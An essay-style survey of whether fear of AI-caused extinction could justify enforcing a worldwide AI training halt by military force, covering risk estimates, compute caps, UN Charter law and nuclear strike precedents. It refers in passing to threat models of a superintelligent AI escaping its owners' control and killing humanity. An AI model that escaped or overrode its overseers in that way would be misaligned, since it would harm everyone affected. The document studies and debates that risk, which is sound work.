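# Whether near-certain AI doom would justify enforcing a development halt by military force

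## Background: catastrophe estimates, AI hardware and the law on force

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity unless governments stop its development. A few add that the halt would have to cover every country and that states should be ready to enforce it by military force. The best-known statement of that view is a March 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which called for an end to all large training runs and a willingness to bomb any data centre that broke the ban. A training run is the long computation, on many specialised chips, that produces an AI model. Yudkowsky feared superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build it.

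A halt is an enforced worldwide stop to AI training above a set level. Other people have proposed voluntary or six-month pauses. A halt goes further because it includes an enforcement clause, which sets out what happens to anyone who violates the halt.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

A catastrophe estimate, informally called p(doom), is a person's probability that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. It expresses a degree of belief, and nobody can derive it from past cases because there are none.

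In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely they thought future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A minority of very high answers raised the mean. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so no more than about one researcher in twenty answered above 70%. Wording made little difference, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports a median of 5% for three similar questions and 10% for a fourth. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their answers clustered around 10%, but Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what humans had written.

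The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of a narrower event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median estimate for this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030. Amateur and professional forecasters who don't work on AI have tended to give lower estimates. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarised an earlier tournament that included superforecasters, who have outstanding records on ordinary forecasting questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction through AI by the end of the century, while the median superforecaster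 gave 0.38%.

Individual estimates cover nearly the whole scale. Among the pioneers of modern neural networks, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. It also lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%, Yudkowsky at over 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The list draws on Wikipedia and on PauseAI, a campaign group, and people revise their estimates, so it shows little more than their rough order. Yudkowsky gave a figure of 99.5% in *DoomsdAI*, a 2025 profile in the newspaper DT Next.

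Near-certain doom, then, means an estimate of roughly 90% or above. A small minority holds it, even among people who take the danger seriously.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that these estimates are reliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that forecasters can be held to account by tying a forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. That doesn't work for human extinction, but forecasters can be scored on smaller disasters. Tetlock is now involved in a project that asks automated forecasters about disasters with various death tolls, from a thousand upwards. The automated forecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at under 5%. Hinton, whose own estimate is among the most quoted, has conceded that “nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate”.

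Estimates also differ in the event they describe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while the 2023 researchers' estimates had no deadline. The difference between conditional and unconditional estimates is larger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a conditional claim in its title. If someone gives a 50% chance that anybody builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if they do, their unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%, leaving aside other routes to disaster. The case for a halt depends mainly on the 95%, since a halt is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence this way.

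Support for a halt does not require near-certainty either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI and expect catastrophe, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that nuclear regulators demand strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. That reasoning supports an agreement but does not settle what the parties may do to a country that refuses to join.

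### Why a halt looks enforceable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that training a leading AI model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips. A halt would be hopeless if anyone could do it on a home computer. Companies usually house the chips in large buildings with heavy cooling, and the biggest sites draw as much electricity as a city. These buildings are harder to hide than software, which can cross a border unseen, because they stay in one place and their electricity use leaves a record. The chips' supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

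Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on these facts. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing sales, requiring owners to report them, watching power consumption, inspecting suspicious sites and listening to whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to find, because inspectors could track them from the few factories that make them. Monitors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

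The treaty's central rule is a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing operations used to train one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The draft would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. This would outlaw runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues argue that the cap should be this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a cap set too high could be fatal.

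A hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips, which fit in one room, could perform 10<sup>24</sup> training operations in about two months. Each chip can sustain very roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so one chip alone would need 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or close to 5,800 days. Satellites and power meters are well suited to finding the giant sites where companies train the leading models, but enforcing a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations also takes inspectors, sales records and informants.

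Algorithmic progress makes the difficulty worse. Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained just under a fixed cap next year will be more capable than one trained just under it today. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, for example, a run that now needs a hundred times the permitted amount would fall under the cap in less than seven years. The parties could lower the cap, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters of chips under suspicion. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some AI research as well. Because research leaves few physical traces, the drafters rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police it. They believe their scheme would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warn that new training methods, wider ownership of chips or a looser supply chain could undermine it.

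A halt also has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They envisage putting pressure on reluctant countries mostly through ordinary diplomacy, using incentives, export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If a state outside the agreement can get enough chips and ignores this pressure, the countries enforcing the halt must either tolerate its AI development or stop it by force.

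### When international law allows force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states from using or threatening force against another country's territory or political independence. The ban on threats matters here because a policy of striking forbidden data centres would be meant to work mostly by deterrence. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the International Court of Justice applied the ban on force to all weapons, regardless of their technology, and AI, which has many peaceful uses, is not in itself a weapon.

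*Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) sets out the UN Charter's two explicit exceptions to its ban on force. The first is authorisation by the Security Council under Chapter VII. The Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions and, if it considers them inadequate, authorise military action under Article 42. Chapter VII does not require an armed attack, so the Council could in principle decide that a forbidden training run threatened the peace. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Authorising force against a small country is therefore at least conceivable if the United States and China agree, but authorising it against either of them is not.

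The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's inherent right to defend itself “if an armed attack occurs”. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state may act before the blow falls, and the argument turns on a distinction that everyday language blurs:

- A pre-emptive attack is force against an attack believed to be about to happen.
- A preventive attack is force against a threat that may arise later, and may never arise at all.

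Politicians often say "preemption" when they mean "prevention". The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy spoke of acting "preemptively" against enemies even when the time and place of their attack were uncertain, which is prevention in the sense used here. Hardly anyone accepts that doctrine as law. O'Meara finds that scholars have denounced it almost universally and that virtually no state practice supports it, apart from that of the United States and Israel. Britain and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half the world's states, have both rejected it.

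Pre-emption has a stronger legal basis, but it is still disputed. The usual test dates from 1837, when British forces crossed into American territory and burned the *Caroline*, a ship supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was “instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation”. Lawyers take this to mean that the attack must be imminent and that force must be necessary, with no milder option that would work. Many scholars now accept a right to act within those limits, but a large group of states does not, and the International Court of Justice has twice left the question open.

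Some governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Australia, interpret imminence more loosely, considering the circumstances of a threat as well as its timing. On this reading, a state may act early if waiting would leave it without any effective defence. O'Meara takes this reading seriously but doubts that it is yet the accepted law. It is the best legal argument available to an advocate of strikes. Someone who believes that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed will say that the last chance to act comes before the training run ends.

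Even so, a preventive strike on a data centre would normally fail the legal test for self-defence. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that permits it has not decided to attack anyone. The feared harm would come from a future system escaping its owners' control, at a date nobody can predict. Force would usually fail the necessity requirement too, because sanctions, export controls and negotiation would still be available. On O'Meara's account, even the loose reading requires a positively identified future armed attack and excludes force against latent threats, however grave. A government could estimate the chance of catastrophe at 99% and still lack a right of self-defence. The case would be different if a state were about to use an AI system to launch an attack, because there would then be an attack to pre-empt. In a war already under way, the laws of war would decide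 whether a particular data centre is a lawful target.

Treaty enforcement differs from both kinds of early attack because it rests on consent. States that sign a halt agreement can accept inspections and penalties. They can perhaps even agree in advance to the destruction of forbidden equipment on their own soil, although lawyers would dispute whether that consent still held if a state later changed its mind. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over any other agreement they make. However many states sign, they cannot remove the protection that Article 2(4) gives to a state that did not, which is why the wording on self-defence in the treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026 matters so much.

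## From 1945: force urged or used against dangerous technologies

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and some prominent people wanted it to threaten war to stop anyone else from building one. In later decades governments bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. These cases are the closest thing to evidence on what an enforcement clause would achieve. Iran hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but as part of a war, not to enforce a limit on AI.

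### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). This would make cheating easier to spot, because any plant making bomb material outside the authority's control would be proof of a violation. A compute cap works in much the same way, because inspectors who find a forbidden training run don't need to establish what its owners intend.

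Baruch wanted states to agree in advance on penalties for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. He left the severity to them, but insisted that punishment be swift and that no great power be able to block it. “There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements,” he told the commission. He worried mainly that once the authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving the Security Council little time for debate.

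The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also wanted the bomb banned first, while the United States would reduce its arsenal only as controls took effect, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The commission adopted the plan 10–0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it failed within weeks. A softer clause on punishment might not have saved it. Soviet cables in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

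### Russell's ultimatum and the American debate

In 1947 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, proposed that the West build an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to accept international control or face war. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) collects his statements from these years. Russell believed that without a world government a nuclear war would come sooner or later. He expected the Soviets to give in to a threat, but thought that if they didn't, a war fought soon might be short because only one side would have atomic bombs. He had also set conditions for such a war, including that the alliance could win without exhausting itself and that the resulting world government would be democratic.

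By the following spring, Russell no longer believed the threat would make the Russians yield without war, as he told a correspondent, Walter Marseille (Russell, 1948). If war came soon, he expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe and the first atomic bombs to fall there. He thought the region would be lost to civilisation for centuries unless the West could prevent that invasion. “Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while,” he wrote, though he hoped that waiting a few years would allow the West to hold its lines in Germany and Italy.

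Scholars still disagree about whether this was a call for preventive war. Perkins thinks it was a conditional one, and he sees a large moral difference between a threat you expect to succeed and one you expect to have to carry out. He finds the second kind only in the letter to Marseille. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell was trying to prevent a war, much as a police officer may threaten a suspect with a heavy charge to get a confession. The philosopher Douglas Lackey considered the distinction nearly worthless when the ultimatum required a great power to give up its sovereignty.

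Russell complained that newspapers had dropped his conditions. In *Lord Russell's Address* (1948), a statement to The Times, he denied urging immediate war but still supported being ready to use force. In a 1959 interview he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called. Advocates of an enforcement clause face the same difficulty, because even if they hope nobody ever uses it, they still have to defend what happens if deterrence fails.

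Others who feared the bomb proposed alternatives. Albert Einstein wanted willing countries to set up a world authority without the Soviet Union but allow it to join later. The American diplomat George Kennan recommended patient containment, and warned that public threats could make it impossible for Soviet leaders to back down even when they wanted to. Blitz considers Russell's failure to answer Kennan a weakness.

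Military planners in Washington drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks, according to Perkins. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said, “If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?” The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The following April NSC-68, the document that set out American Cold War strategy, rejected preventive war. It said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and “morally corrosive”, and that allies would doubt Washington had tried every peaceful option. Victory would also leave the ideological conflict unsettled and make a stable international order harder to build.

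The war that Russell and von Neumann expected has not happened in more than 75 years. That doesn't prove the danger was small. The superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and we can't tell from a single history how much luck it took to avoid one. But two of the century's most able thinkers were confident enough in a forecast of catastrophe to contemplate starting a war that would have killed millions, and the forecast has so far been wrong.

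### Control without an enforcement clause

The system that eventually limited the spread of nuclear weapons was very different from the one Baruch proposed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material and reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. The treaty has no clause allowing members to bomb a country that violates it or refuses to join.

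President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Soufan Center (2025) credits a deliberate American strategy of deterrence for limiting the spread. Export controls and security guarantees to allies also helped. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and then tested a bomb.

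Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes many attacks on nuclear programmes that governments planned and then abandoned. Kennedy's officials considered using Taiwanese saboteurs or even tactical nuclear weapons against China's programme. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea. China, Pakistan and North Korea all eventually got the bomb. An advocate of force can fairly blame restraint for this, although none of the three has used a nuclear weapon, and Fuhrmann thinks the Indian raid would probably have started a war.

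### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and it was under IAEA safeguards, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, was certain that Saddam Hussein would have used it to make bombs. If Israel had waited, Begin said, “Another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people.” On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions.

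Defenders of Yudkowsky's TIME article have cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent for attacking a data centre. The strike shows that a state can destroy a facility in a hostile country without starting a wider war. It is a weaker precedent for treaty enforcement, because Israel acted alone and was not enforcing an agreement that Iraq had broken.

Historians also dispute whether the raid worked. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, defends the raid, arguing that Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 delayed their nuclear programmes for much longer than rebuilding would have taken. Neither country has acquired a bomb. After the 1981 raid, France, which had been Iraq's main nuclear supplier, refused to help its programme.

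Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a less favourable conclusion. She found that the attack triggered a new covert weapons programme, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She explained in a later Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the expertise it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor outside IAEA supervision, not to make plutonium for weapons there. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, also judged the reactor poorly suited to producing plutonium.

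After the raid on Osirak, Saddam gave the nuclear research centre ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. The 1991 Gulf War, which Saddam provoked by invading Kuwait, stopped the programme. Without that war, Osirak might now be the standard example of a preventive attack that backfired. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses it to illustrate what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful strike leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

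Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, and he might have started a weapons programme anyway, perhaps with French equipment. But Begin's certainty about the reactor's purpose does not fit the evidence Braut-Hegghammer found. Iraq also replaced the inspected programme that Israel destroyed with a secret one that outsiders knew far less about.

A less famous attack on Iraq resembles treaty enforcement more closely. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing UN nuclear inspections. Fuhrmann reports that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. But the United States had two advantages that a government enforcing a halt against an undefeated major power would lack: Iraq had recently lost a war to a large coalition, and the Security Council had imposed the inspections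 as a condition of the ceasefire.

### The record from 1942 to 2007

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities, from the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor. It finds that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Wartime strikes were less effective because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi facilities untouched because the United States didn't know they existed.

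The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. A later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Both countries had concentrated their work at one known site and relied heavily on foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran would be harder to stop because it had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and could rebuild with its own experts.

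Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the strikes that delayed a programme came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. An advocate of strikes on AI projects would have the same problem, because the best time to destroy a training site is before it has produced a dangerous model, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

In an earlier study of why states attack nuclear facilities, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) assembled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of what the other state would do with the bomb was the strongest influence. They found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers in general, although both clearly mattered in some cases. American officials judged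 the military consequences of bombing China or North Korea too severe, and India worried about how the world would react to a raid on Kahuta. If the general pattern holds for AI, a government that believed doom was nearly certain would probably accept severe consequences to stop a rival. This prediction concerns the government's behaviour, not whether its belief would be correct.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find new suppliers. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner, and after an attack its leaders have a stronger motive to finish the bomb. If the same holds for AI, strikes would be most effective against a small country that depends on imported chips, and least effective against the United States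 or China.

### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 were a severe test of these ideas. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June, and the United States hit three of the sites on 22 June. The campaign succeeded against equipment, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment altogether, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

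It was much less successful at accounting for the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to the roughly 90% considered weapons grade. The agency can no longer say how much is left or where it is. Its director, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*.

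After the bombing started on 13 June, the IAEA went from partial knowledge of Iran's main nuclear sites to almost none. Its inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, and the agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September but cancelled them in November. The strikes did not cause all of the lost oversight, since Iran had already restricted inspections in 2021 and the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations the day before the attacks.

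The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After three months of war, the IAEA's assessment of Iran's nuclear program had hardly changed (The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, 2026). American intelligence analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany were pressing Iran to let the inspectors back in (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*,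 2026).

Without inspections, outsiders cannot measure how far the strikes set Iran back. Defenders of the strikes can say that Iran has no known working enrichment plant and no known bomb, and that any delay is worthwhile. But the first 12 days of bombing led to a second, longer war within nine months, and the most important material may well have survived both. A halt on AI would depend on inspectors at least as much as nuclear control does, so enforcing it by a strike in one place could make it harder to verify elsewhere.

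### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* generalises the fear behind these cases. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mostly by luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare material and large factories. He argues that if anyone had been able to release the same energy with household materials, civilisation would probably not have survived the discovery.

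He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that states strongly disapprove of, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that some would act destructively even if it greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

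Bostrom describes several ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

- A technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people are enough.
- Powerful states gain both the means and an incentive to cause devastation, for example because whoever strikes first would win.
- Many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a more severe form of global warming.
- A technology carries a hidden danger, and its inventors set off the disaster by accident.

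Superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagines it fits the last description best, because a developer would go ahead believing the system was safe. Bostrom's historical example is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it wouldn't, and went ahead. In 1954, however, American scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

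Bostrom considers two general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. Preventive policing would let states stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act. In his extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, while software and human officers watch for signs of danger. Effective global governance would stop states from defecting, even where they saw vital interests at stake. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to favour them, though other reasons may outweigh it, and he doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

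Bostrom's argument makes it hard to dismiss a halt merely because it would be intrusive. But anyone who accepts the argument must still decide, as Russell did in 1948, what to do about a great power that refuses to join. A war to create global governance could itself cause devastation on the scale Bostrom defines.

### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

Large-scale AI training resembles nuclear technology in that both depend on conspicuous facilities and a narrow supply chain. In both cases, inspectors who verify compliance could also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks. Daley warns that AI may offer less basis for restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested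 on rough equality between the superpowers, whereas a country that expects a permanent advantage from winning an AI race has little reason to accept limits.

Civilian use weakens the comparison. Reactors have peaceful purposes too, but nuclear technology is a fairly small part of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar, that monitoring would expose a state's military and economic secrets. A strike would also harm more civilians, since the same data centre might be running services for hospitals and banks.

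Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. Iran can't duplicate its missing stockpile, a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds that somebody has to store and guard. A trained model is a file, and once a copy exists elsewhere, destroying the building where it was trained achieves little. An attacker would have to act before training ended and hope that nobody had saved an intermediate version. The methods can spread through publications and researchers who change jobs or countries, as nuclear expertise did, but without the long delay of building enrichment plants.

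AI also has no agreed danger threshold. Physicists know roughly how much highly enriched uranium a bomb requires, and the IAEA sets its inspection goals accordingly. The compute cap in the MIRI draft is only a precaution, and companies have already exceeded it without catastrophe. A government that bombed a site for exceeding the cap could not show that the training run there would have been dangerous.

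Almost all the recorded attacks hit countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969 but held back. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, but they landed far from it. Security scholars have since developed theories about attacks on AI projects, but the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and no state has ever halted a nuclear power's programme by bombing it.

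## March 2023: the call to shut down large training runs and the first reactions

At the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign, and on 29 March he explained why in TIME, under the headline “Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down”.

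Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the people who had asked for it, but he thought they had understated the danger. They had written about “human-competitive” intelligence, while he was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, so he expected one built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone on Earth. He gave no percentage, but called this “the obvious thing that would happen”.

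More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about 60 times the length of the proposed six-month pause. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive this one. He also believed that many AI researchers privately feared a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. Since no single company could solve that problem by stopping, he wanted the rest of humanity to step in.

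### The programme in TIME

Yudkowsky first demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. If the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it wanted to prevent a disaster that would kill people in both countries, not to gain an advantage. The only exemption he could imagine was for AI trained purely to solve problems in biology, without text from the internet, and he would drop that at once if it complicated matters.

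He also said governments should shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train leading models, and end the training runs on them. They should set a compute cap, for which he suggested no figure, and lower it over the years as algorithms became more efficient. Governments would track every GPU sold and make agreements with other countries to stop the work from moving abroad.

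He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and “be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike”. He also asked them to state explicitly in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI was “a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange”, and said that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to make large training runs less likely.

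This wording could allow an attack on a building before the state had trained anything there, based on what foreign intelligence agencies believed about its purpose. Iraq lost its unfinished reactor in much the same way in 1981. Yudkowsky later wrote of destroying the data centre “preemptively”, but the correct legal term would be “preventive”, because no attack would be imminent. He did not mention any ultimatum or sanctions that should come first. He may have left them out for lack of time, since he has said that TIME gave him one day to write the article.

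The nuclear passage ranks extinction as worse than nuclear war and calls on governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to make large training runs less likely. The ranking is easier to accept, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The request is harder to accept, because a large training run would not necessarily cause extinction. Whether the risk makes sense depends on how likely such a run is to end in catastrophe and whether a strike would stop the run.

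Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of these measures, and he expected everyone to die. In a note of 31 March he called the measures a horrible last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options.

### The headlines and the White House briefing

Some of the first coverage played down the airstrikes. Business Insider opened with the words “shut it all down” and Yudkowsky's complaint that the letter didn't go far enough. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* emphasized the use of force, reporting that he wanted the world to “threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology”.

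The headline is a blunt but defensible reading of how Yudkowsky ranked the two outcomes. The claim about nuclear threats is wrong, because he had proposed an airstrike. He explained on 31 March that any nuclear exchange would begin with retaliation by the country that lost its data centre, and added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. Vice printed the original sentences further down, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference.

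Vice also objected that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, it would start a war, and the correction does not answer this objection. American forces had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and Vice found it hard to imagine Washington answering an airstrike on San Antonio with anything less than its full military strength. In an example Yudkowsky gave two days after the article, the United States, China and Britain were on the same side and Russia refused. If one of the two leading AI powers refused instead, his plan would offer little beyond accepting the risk of nuclear war.

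The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day, on 30 March. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles issued the previous October. Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause “literally everyone on Earth will die”, and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this “does not sound good”.

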